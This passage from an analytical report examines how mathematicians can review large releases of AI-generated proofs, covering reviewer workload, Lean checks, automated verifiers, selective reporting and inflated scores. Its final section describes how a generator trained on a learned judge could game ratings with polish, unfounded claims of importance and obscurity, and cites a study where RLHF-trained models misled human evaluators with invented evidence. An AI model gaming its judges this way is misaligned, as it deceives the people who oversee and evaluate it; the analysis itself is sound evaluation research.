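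Organisers can collect scores without first deciding whether a result's origin should matter. They can follow ITCS by asking for a score while the origin is hidden, then revealing it and asking for another. If they publish both, readers who think origin is irrelevant can use the first score, and others can use the second. The difference would be the first direct measurement of how much the label changes mathematicians' minds, though probably an underestimate, since people are reluctant to revise a score.

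## How many results experts can judge

Larger panels, blinded rewriting and second scores can make a verdict more trustworthy, but they all take more of the experts' time. First Proof's referees judged 39 solutions in June 2026, while OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the results and linked to a public GitHub repository, which groups the manuscripts into 372 "families". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so it corresponds roughly to one problem. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. It used one fixed procedure for most of the results, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT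 Pro. The exceptions include the work behind the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which people edited for readability. OpenAI also published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, and promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the manuscripts are the results that OpenAI "judged significant enough to publish". If so, OpenAI made the first judgement of significance itself. The model may also have chosen some of the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. First Proof's questions, by contrast, all came from mathematicians.

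Reports differ on how many results had machine-checked proofs in Lean, but by either count most of the collection had none. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, while Information Age (2026) counted 300 formalised "main results". They probably counted different things. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) quotes the repository's figure of about 42% of "top-line results" with Lean formalisations, which is about 300 manuscripts if each has one top-line result. The figure of 127 seems to count whole problems, and it is 34% of the 372 families. Both figures can be right if the formalised families contain an average of 2.4 formalised manuscripts each, which is plausible because the average family has 1.9 manuscripts and some have many more. Some of the gap may also come from the dates of the counts, because OpenAI kept adding formalisations.

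OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which shows how errors can spread within such a collection. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. OpenAI revised 14 of them, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying which results depended on which.

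The best-documented outside checks had covered only a small part of the collection by the end of November. Specialists had read the quasi-Riemann manuscripts. Experts had confirmed the mistakes that the checking program OSVerify found in 11 preprints, and Liu reports that the main conclusions still held after revision. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but thought that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs.

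### The arithmetic of review

In First Proof's second batch, 30 referees spent two days reviewing 39 solutions, a rough rate of 1.5 referee-days per solution. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 referee-days, or five years of one person's working time. This seems manageable, since the more than 8,000 people who signed the Fields medallists' declaration could supply that time by giving a little over an hour each.

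The estimate is much too low, partly because OpenAI's manuscripts are longer. The human proofs in First Proof's second batch were at most eight pages long, while many of OpenAI's papers exceed 100 pages. If First Proof's AI solutions averaged 12 pages and reading time is proportional to length, a 100-page manuscript would take about 13 referee-days.

The estimate also assumes two or three referees per manuscript, which may be enough to check correctness. But if mathematicians judge significance about as reliably as journal reviewers in other fields judge papers, it would take eight judges per manuscript to reach a reliability of 0.8.

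| Assumption | Referee-days for 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|
| First Proof's rate for every manuscript | 1,100 |
| One manuscript in five has 100 pages, and the rest have 12 | 2,700 |
| Eight judges per manuscript, all manuscripts short | 3,600 |
| Eight judges, and one manuscript in five has 100 pages | 8,800 |

The last figure is equivalent to 40 years of work for one person. It may be too low, because OpenAI's readers usually don't have a human solution to consult, as First Proof's referees did.

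The biggest omission is that hardly any of the 8,000 signatories could judge any particular manuscript. First Proof recruited three specialists for each of its ten problems. Doing the same for 372 families would require filling 1,116 reviewer places, many in fields with very few qualified people. If ten 100-page manuscripts fell in a specialty that only six people know well, reviewing them would take about 130 referee-days, or a month (22 working days) without teaching or research for each of the six. Some of them may also have a stake in the outcome because the proofs build on their own work.

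New results will also keep arriving while experts review the existing ones. OpenAI's model had been in training only since 28 August, so the company produced the whole collection in about 28 working days. If it kept up that pace, reviewing this one company's results would take 40 full-time referees, even by the lowest estimate in the table.

### Checking proofs in Lean first

Experts can save time by reviewing only results that already have a Lean proof. They can then skip the line-by-line reading and consider whether the theorem matters. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced its Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

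This policy would leave out most of the October release. At First Proof's rate, the 417 or so manuscripts without Lean proofs would still take about 640 referee-days to review. Formalisation may also be uneven across subjects. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, and only seven seemed relevant to him. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, so a reader who waited for Lean would miss the other 29, whatever their significance.

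Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, which can be slow. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. They kept it for about a month. A highly critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the committee's latest assessment of the main material as mostly a check that the Lean version agrees with the claims in words. The post concludes that the manuscript contained few of the new ideas the subject needs, so its significance remained in dispute even after the committee's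 month of work.

A Lean proof may also verify a different argument from the one in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Eigner and colleagues call a check "statement-faithful" if it establishes the theorem the author stated, and "argument-faithful" if it also follows the author's proof. A statement-faithful check is enough for a judge who cares only about what follows from a theorem. But if a judge values the ideas in the written proof and the Lean file contains a different argument, nobody has verified those ideas.

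Hansen and two colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a translation is faithful. Eigner and colleagues therefore try to reduce the human work to a few decisions. In their procedure, a person fixes the list of claims before any software runs, so that an AI can't replace a claim with an easier one unnoticed. The software then translates each formal statement back into an ordinary sentence. It also changes one hypothesis at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes after a change that ought to matter, the proof never used that hypothesis. If a sentence is ambiguous, the software tests both readings and a person decides which was meant. This division of labour seems sensible, but they demonstrated it on a single example with two claims, so it is too early to know how much time it would save on a 100-page paper.

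### Asking for better papers

Whoever produces a result can also save reviewers' time by explaining it well, since an expert who gives up on a proof can't say whether it is correct or important. The October papers varied a great deal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". OpenAI has promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases.

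If a person takes five days to rewrite a paper, the upper end of the First Proof referee's estimate, and the rewrite saves each later reader half a day, the time saved equals the time spent after ten readers. A famous theorem will easily have that many readers, but a technical result in a narrow specialty may not. Rewriting by hand therefore makes sense mainly for results that many people will want to read, and somebody has to identify those first.

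Experts would need much less effort if the producer's model did the rewriting, which is a good reason to expect the company to do it. But clearer prose doesn't help if the model still passes over the hardest steps, as many of First Proof's entrants did. It also doesn't make the collection shorter. OpenAI published a guide of about 40 pages to help people navigate it, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found merely going through the list of abstracts overwhelming.

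### Reading a random sample

An organiser could estimate the quality of the whole collection by having specialists properly review 50 of the 372 families, chosen at random. At First Proof's rate, this would take about 150 referee-days. The organiser should sample families rather than single manuscripts, because manuscripts in one family may share an error, as the three withdrawn ones did.

If the reviewers judge 20 of the 50 main results worth publishing, the estimate for the whole collection is 40%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to test a claim that nearly all of the results are publishable, or that nearly all are worthless. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts can't support such an estimate for the whole release because he chose them from his own field.

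Sampling is a poor way to find the best results. If five of the 372 families contain a landmark result, a random sample of 50 has a 48% chance of missing all five. An organiser could have experts read every result on famous problems and a random sample of the others, but this would miss most of the excellent answers to questions that nobody had heard of.

### Language models as first readers

Language models can read every manuscript, and experts could concentrate on those the models flag. In OSVerify, an example of this approach, one agent divides a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and a second classifies each as unreal, minor or substantial. The developers want OSVerify to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

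They tested it on 94 solutions to First Proof's problems, 59 of them wrong, using deliberately weak models. With one of these models, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong solutions, and 62% after the second agent had extra training. A vote among 16 separate judgements by the same model rejected only 36%. A single judgement was useless as a filter because it could stay within the 5% limit only by passing every solution.

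If half of 100 proofs were wrong, the best version of the filter would reject about 31 of the wrong proofs and two or three of the correct ones. Experts would have about 67 proofs left to read, 19 of them wrong. That cuts their reading by only a third, though stronger models should do better.

The results on OpenAI's 11 preprints suggest that such programs are better used to show experts where to look for mistakes than to reject papers. A rule that rejected every paper with a nontrivial mistake would have thrown out all 11, even though their main conclusions survived and the papers were worth repairing. Experts could also use the programs to check published work, since *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OSVerify found mistakes in papers from leading journals. Liu estimates that a run takes one to five hours, and confirming an error is usually faster than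 finding one. These figures come from people connected with the program, so an independent test would be valuable.

A quick opinion from a chatbot is much weaker evidence. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Without an expert's reading, nobody can tell whether the model was right.

A model that could predict which theorems experts will find significant would save far more time than OSVerify, which checks correctness, but there is little evidence that models can do this. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Shubhra Mishra and colleagues compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematical problems are with ratings by people recruited online and by competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, but they did not reproduce the spread of human opinion,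 and the models' reasons correlated only weakly with the reasons people chose. Olympiad competitors are very good at mathematics, but they weren't judging research in a specialty, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model could screen new theorems.

A future study with research mathematicians should compare the model with a second expert. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.34, two experts' scores will correlate at about 0.34. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average score of a huge panel would correlate with a single expert's scores at only √0.34, or about 0.58. A model that reached a correlation of 0.45 would predict an expert's scores better than another expert does, even though 0.45 may look low.

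### A program for judging novelty

Novelty seems easier to automate than significance, because it depends on what is already in the literature. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, presents AViD, a program that takes a paper and returns one of eight verdicts on the novelty of its theorems. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates each theorem into Lean.
2. Lean tries six automatic tactics on the statement. If one of them proves it within seconds, AViD classifies the theorem as trivial.
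3. If none does, AViD searches Mathlib, and then two indexes that list about 17 million statements from papers and textbooks. A language model decides whether each match is equivalent to the theorem, more general, more specific or different.
4. If the theorem is already in Mathlib, AViD compares the new proof with the existing one by the results each relies on.

For the last step, AViD computes the distance

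d = 1 − (results used by both proofs) / (results used by either proof),

and treats the proof as new if d is above 0.5. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, so their distance was 1 − 5/18, or 0.72. But when Porto tried Euclid's and Euler's very different proofs that there are infinitely many primes, both Lean versions ended up calling the same ready-made theorem from Mathlib, and the distance was exactly 0.5. The number therefore measures how different the Lean files are, which may not match how different the ideas are.

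The test for triviality also misses some trivial statements. It correctly caught n + 0 = n, but it passed the statement that a number is even exactly when 2 divides it, which no mathematician would want to review.

Porto then tried AViD on ten real papers. Authors had withdrawn five because the results were already known, and the other five were controls from the same fields and years. In this trial the program translated only the statements, so it compared no proofs and could not return three of its eight verdicts. Seven translations met the program's own criteria. Porto compared these with the originals and judged only four to be faithful. One of the other three captured only half of an equivalence. In an earlier attempt, the language model had defined "congruent number" as "true", which Lean accepts.

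All four faithful translations came from the withdrawn papers. Those papers may have had simpler statements, but Porto had also chosen the language model for its performance on those five papers. Since none of the control translations was faithful, the trial can't measure how often AViD would wrongly call a new theorem old. One person did the human review by reading seven formal statements, and without it three wrong translations would have counted as successes. For now, a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is new would do better to use the search indexes directly and judge the matches.

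### A search for new ideas

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for something closer to significance. Xie treats OpenAI's release as a source of "instruments", meaning lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that mathematicians could use elsewhere. An instrument can be valuable even if the paper's final theorem is not, and it may still be valid if the rest of the proof fails.

Xie chose 38 of the 372 families because their problems were prominent. An AI read each family once, usually picked up to three candidate instruments, followed them through the proof and compared them with earlier work. It then classified them as new, a new combination of known ingredients, incremental or unclear. A recurring pattern was an established method applied in a new setting. Some instruments received the top grade, including one from a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central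 problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Xie found no new theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, a framework that has transformed parts of number theory since 2011.

A later review checked the theorem statements and selected arguments and corrected some of them, but it did not independently validate the novelty grades or certify the proofs. Xie didn't compile any of the Lean files, and some entries in the second group relied partly on the model's background knowledge instead of a new literature search. The grades are therefore suggestions about where to look. They also cover only prominent problems, so they give no information about the other 334 families, where experts have the least idea what to read.

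One result suggests that the method can find something useful. In a separate paper, Xie used a lemma from a manuscript about circuits with three layers of logic gates to derive a lower bound on the size of circuits with any fixed number of layers. If that proof is correct, the lemma has already helped to prove something its source did not. This is direct evidence of significance for anyone who thinks significance depends on what mathematicians do with a result. No panel had to predict the lemma's usefulness, but someone had to write another research paper to demonstrate it.

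### Credit for reading and explaining

Most of these methods leave some work that only a specialist can do, and specialists have had little professional reason to do it because universities hire and promote mathematicians mainly for proving theorems. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from valuing the first proof of a result most, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work.

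The report recommends that departments give credit for exposition, formalisation, new questions and the upkeep of shared resources. It describes turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution. Job applicants could submit explanatory videos or other evidence that they can explain mathematics to different audiences. For large collaborations, the report suggests naming each person's role, as laboratory sciences do. Possible roles include validation and review.

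These changes would make it easier for a young mathematician to spend six months understanding one of OpenAI's manuscripts. They could also increase the number of judges over time, since someone who has rewritten a difficult proof is well placed to assess the next one in the same area. But the recommendation on AI proofs applies to "a significant result", so someone must first decide which of the hundreds of manuscripts deserve the effort. In the short run, that work falls to people who are already qualified, and the report acknowledges that many of its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

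## How the judgements can be gamed

Experts can read only a small part of what AI systems produce, so they depend on whoever presents a result to say how many problems the system tried, which ideas are new and who has checked the proof. A presenter can therefore get a better verdict without improving the mathematics. Even if nobody means to mislead, a model that developers reward for high ratings from experts may learn to earn them without proving better theorems.

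Companies have already presented AI mathematics in ways that inflate judgements of its significance, though there is often no clear evidence that they meant to. No published experiment seems to have tested the prediction that a system trained on mathematicians' ratings of significance would game them, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

### Borrowing a problem's fame

Solving a famous problem can impress readers who don't understand the proof, because the problem's significance is already established. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have turned mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing". OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, which would mean that competition decided the timing.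 Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport's guess that the unit distance result in May had more to do with marketing than with advancing computer-aided mathematics.

There are also good reasons to test models on mathematics. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI points out that the problems are clearly stated, that people can check the answers, and that one mistake can destroy a long argument. But these reasons apply equally to obscure problems, so they don't explain a preference for famous ones.

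A problem's fame can also lead judges to overrate results that don't solve it. OpenAI's October release reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, but Fakti.bg notes that it solved none of the five. One manuscript proves the Hodge conjecture for "CM abelian varieties", a special class of geometric objects. A reader who recognises only the name "Hodge" can't tell how much of the conjecture that covers. Organisers could ask judges to rate the exact statement proved, with the famous name removed from the title and introduction. Specialists would still recognise the problem, though, and the theorem's connection to it may legitimately add to the theorem's significance.

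One critic charged that the October release as a whole exploited a weakness in how mathematicians earn credit, which is by solving open problems, only a stand-in for new understanding. By running a model on thousands of problems at once, the critic argued, OpenAI could collect much of the available credit without supplying the understanding. The critic added that a company wanting to improve its model would have tried far fewer problems and learned from the results.

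Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI's stated aim to "enable further progress in mathematics". According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI says it expanded these tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to measure further progress. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI plans to continue such tests, arguing that AI could give researchers new tools for discovery.

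The need for harder tests is a partial defence against the charge. If a model solves about one problem in eleven, a test with 200 problems yields only about 18 solutions, too few to compare its performance across fields. But that comparison also requires the failures, which OpenAI hasn't published. The aim of helping mathematics is hard to reconcile with papers that experts found unreadable, although OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results. Outsiders can't determine OpenAI's motive, but whatever it was, another company could deliberately exploit the weakness in how mathematicians earn credit.

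### Successes without the failures

OpenAI's 372 families of results equal about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it posed, but that isn't a success rate. The company apparently published only what it judged significant, so the model may have solved other problems whose answers seemed dull. Some of the published proofs may turn out to be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has released no data on which problems the model couldn't solve.

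The number of failures matters even to someone judging a single theorem, if nobody has checked the proof in Lean. Suppose a company filters its model's proofs before publication, and the filter passes 95% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The model finds correct proofs for 350 problems and writes a wrong proof for every other problem it attempts. If it attempts 700 problems, the filter passes about 332 correct proofs and 7 wrong ones, so 2% of the published proofs are wrong. If it attempts 4,000, the filter passes the same number of correct proofs but 73 wrong ones, so 18% of the published proofs are wrong. A reader should trust each paper less in the second case.

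Leaving out failures also makes success look cheap. In August, OpenAI estimated that the tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per solution. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many other problems the company had spent money on without solving them. If OpenAI had also spent $200 on each of 90 failures, each solution would have cost $2,000.

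A company can also leave out failed attempts at the same problem. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an internal model's answers to First Proof's first ten problems and discloses that some were the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgement. An answer chosen this way shows that the model can solve the problem, but not how often it does. First Proof prevented such selection in its second batch by allowing only one attempt.

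Research in medicine has measured how much selective reporting can distort a literature. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the US drug regulator to the versions published in journals. The regulator considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive.

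As a remedy, AGMAI proposes that labs say how they chose their problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" their models failed to solve. OpenAI gave only the number of problems it attempted, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Even under AGMAI's proposal, a lab can leave failures out of the count by deciding that those problems were harder than the ones its model solved.

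A list of problems published in advance removes that choice. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 Erdős problems and cited Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five problems of that calibre by August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) requires a model to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, and attempts outside the benchmark's protocol don't count towards the model's score. Anyone can see how many of the 68 a model failed to solve.

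Such a list may not last long. OpenAI's October release solved many of the 68 problems at once, and Epoch AI warns that published solutions may end up in later models' training data. A company can also privately test an unreleased model on the list and announce the score only if it is good. Medical researchers address this problem by registering trials before they start. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register them. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other practices may have changed too.

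A registry of AI attempts at open problems would be harder to enforce, because the attempts take place on the company's own computers. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single agent as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. The same caution applies to a company's count of its own failures.

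### Chosen reviewers and trimmed praise

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. Jackson (2025) reports in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* that three former medallists graded the proofs independently and agreed on the scores. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that the graders had not used the competition's official guidelines. Luong worked for a rival, and the objection doesn't show that any score was wrong. But the complaint about procedure is fair, and it would matter more for judgements of significance, because there is no official marking scheme for checking whether a reviewer was too generous.

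A company can get a flattering verdict from honest reviewers by quoting only the most favourable ones. If nine mathematicians give independent opinions that follow a bell curve, the three most favourable will average about one standard deviation above the mean of all nine. Quoting only those three raises the apparent verdict by that much. OpenAI did something similar with a single opinion in May, when it quoted Bloom's favourable paragraph on the unit distance proof but left out the next one, in which he was more disappointed.

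Sometimes the caveat comes from someone else and gets less attention than the praise. One of the October manuscripts concerns matrix multiplication, in which large grids of numbers are multiplied together. The work grows as a power of the grid's size, and the manuscript lowers the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. thezvi reproduces a post in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares this improvement to Bob Beamon's famous world-record long jump, and a comment from someone else that nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. Both can be right, but people who see only Strogatz's comparison may expect faster computers.

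Reviewers' names can also lend weight to results they haven't reviewed. OpenAI said it had consulted AGMAI on how to release the October results. Engadget then described the results as "confirmed by" AGMAI, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* stated that OpenAI had formed AGMAI, although the group's members say they founded it independently. Readers of both the Engadget and Business Standard articles would have believed that a panel created by OpenAI had approved the company's theorems.

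Other verdicts that circulated that week involved no experts. thezvi repeats a claim that OpenAI had solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and quotes a post whose author had asked language models to rank the discoveries of the past three years. According to the post, 81% of the discoveries in the ranking had come out that day, compared with 59% in a top 100 by Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A gap that wide is a good reason to distrust both rankings until someone compares them with experts' judgements.

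The obvious remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the reviewers, and for every report to be published in full. First Proof did both, but its referees weren't a random sample. The mathematicians who wrote the problems probably suggested people they knew, and those who agreed to referee may have been more interested in AI than those who declined. Publishing the reports also doesn't stop a newspaper from quoting a single sentence. Reviewers can partly protect themselves by putting the caveat in the same sentence as the praise, as Tao did when he called the solution of Erdős problem 728 a milestone.

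### Missing sources and apparent novelty

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, First Proof's referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions in the second batch, even though the harnesses had tried to check their citations. The UCLA harness and ProofCouncil both followed Schwartz's paper on Möbius bands without naming it. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 adapted parts of the paper line by line and reused its terms "T-patterns" and "bends". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its solution, although the first half also followed it closely.

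In Problem 1, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness used arguments similar to those in the logician Dan Turetsky's work without mentioning it. The title of one of his papers even shares keywords with the problem. All five of these solutions passed because First Proof sets a minimum grade for correct work. That rule makes sense in a test of correctness but would be a serious flaw in a test of novelty.

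To judge how new a proof is, an expert has to separate its new ideas from what was already known, using the paper's references and their own memory. When a reference is missing, the expert has to rely on memory alone. Suppose a proof combines five ideas, four of them from earlier papers. The expert will credit it with one new idea if the author cites all four sources, but with three if the author omits two that the expert doesn't know.

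A panel is better than a single judge at catching an omitted source only if its members share what they know. If each of three judges independently has an even chance of knowing the source, the chance that none of them knows it is one in eight. But if they score separately, each still has an even chance of giving undeserved credit, and the panel's score includes half of that credit on average. First Proof's referees could hardly miss the debt to Schwartz, since he was apparently one of them. A panel that excludes everyone with a stake in the work is more likely to miss such a debt.

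Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, changed his opinion in this way in August. OpenAI's model Astra had shown that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the result stunned him until he examined it as he would a human's paper. He and some of his colleagues then found it less novel than it had first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had originally announced that the problems in the batch had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and later corrected this.

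Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the paper, and blames the company's publicity. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University calls OpenAI's omissions of credit deliberate and systematic, and says they point to research misconduct. Astra's result on packing balls in high dimensions depends on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

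The omissions show that missing sources can make a result look more novel than it is, but they don't show that anyone intended this. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without recording its source, and it would do so systematically even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Miller's evidence is consistent with either deliberate plagiarism or careless checking, and both can lead a reviewer to overestimate a result's novelty.

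The literature search that AGMAI asks labs to do would help, but it can miss an idea that appears under another name, and labs have little incentive to find sources that make their results look less original. Organisers can also have someone write down the closest known results before any AI attempts the problem. Schwartz did this in his statement for First Proof, where he named his own paper and predicted that a system might translate its proof. But the person who poses a problem may not know the relevant source, especially if it comes from another field, as the number theory behind the unit distance disproof did.

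Judges could also grade novelty provisionally and rate the result again after a few months, when other specialists have had time to recognise their own ideas in it. This should work well for a result like Astra's on sofic groups, which many people read right away. It would do little for an obscure theorem, because an uncited source can go unnoticed for years if hardly anyone reads the paper.

### Why the winner's score is too high

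Even if everyone presents their work honestly, the result with the highest score has probably been overrated. Suppose an organiser asks experts to rate 100 candidates, with no reason beforehand to prefer any of them, and the scores follow a bell curve. On average, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. It will usually belong to a result that is better than most and also happened to get generous judges.

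The reliability of the scores determines how much of the winner's 2.5 standard deviations is quality and how much is luck. Single reviewers of journal papers in other fields have an average reliability of 0.34. If the judges here are similar, then on average 34% of a score's distance from the mean reflects quality, and the winner's real advantage is about 2.5 × 0.34, or 0.85 standard deviations. Averaging three judges' scores raises reliability to 0.61 and the real advantage to about 1.5 standard deviations.

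The table converts this to points on a ten-point scale, assuming one judge's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of three judges' scores has a smaller standard deviation, about 1.1.

| | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Winner's distance above the mean, in standard deviations | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Part of that distance that is real | 0.85 | 1.5 |
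| Winner's published score | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Average score that new judges would give the winner | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With three judges instead of one, the winner is on average a better result but gets a lower published score. Adding candidates increases how much the winner's score overstates its quality. The best of 1,000 scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, 0.7 more than the best of 100, but with a single judge only about a third of that increase reflects better quality.

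Companies have already benefited from this effect in ratings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If all 27 variants had been equally good, the luckiest would still have scored about two standard errors too high.

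To correct the winner's score, organisers can have new judges rate the winning result and publish only the new rating. If three judges have rated each of 100 results, having three new judges rate the top five adds only 15 reviews to the original 300. The new judges shouldn't know that they are reviewing winners, so the organisers could mix in five results from the middle of the ranking, for a total of 30 extra reviews.

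A second rating by new judges corrects only the chance errors particular to the first judges. If everyone overrates a theorem because nobody knows of an uncited source, the new score will also be too high. A narrow field may also have no other qualified judges. Waiting a year before the second rating gives shared excitement time to fade and other mathematicians time to find problems. But by then people may already have used the first score to award a prize or advertise a model, and the judges' standards may have changed.

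### Training a system to please its judges

A company could use experts' ratings to train a system that writes mathematics. Experts are too slow to rate every output, so the company would probably train a "learned judge", a model that predicts what they would say. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Experts rate a few thousand papers for significance.
2. Developers train the learned judge to predict those ratings from the text.
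3. Another model, the generator, writes new papers, and the learned judge scores them.
4. Training adjusts the generator to make papers like the high-scoring ones more likely.
5. After many rounds, the generator writes papers quite unlike those the experts rated, and nobody knows whether the learned judge's predictions still hold for them.

Training favours whatever raises the score most easily. Suppose the learned judge gives a paper one point for each unit of depth and 0.3 points for each unit of polish. If a round of training could add either 0.1 units of depth or one unit of polish, the added depth would raise the score by 0.1 points and the added polish by 0.3. The generator's papers would become more polished, even though the judge gives more than three times as many points for a unit of depth as for a unit of polish.

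A generator can also raise its score by claiming that its results are important. Most mathematicians who wrote the original papers would have risked their reputations by exaggerating, so an introduction that described applications was fairly good evidence that they existed. The learned judge would pick up this association. The generator has no reputation to lose, and it can add a paragraph claiming applications much more easily than it can find a theorem that has them.

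A proof that is hard to read can also get a better review, if tired readers mistake obscurity for depth or stop looking for errors. Kimmo Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, added a meaningless equation to research abstracts and found that readers with postgraduate degrees tended to rate the research more highly. Those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not, so mathematicians may resist this trick. But they don't always penalise obscurity. One referee of the UCLA harness's solution to First Proof's Problem 6 found its arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were "quite difficult to check line-by-line", and still rated it essentially flawless on a technical level. Training a system on such verdicts would do little to make its writing clearer, and could make it less clear if clarity exposed its mistakes.

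The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some answers cited invented evidence, and the programs became harder to read. Research mathematicians would have more time and expertise than these judges, but a long manuscript is also much harder to check.

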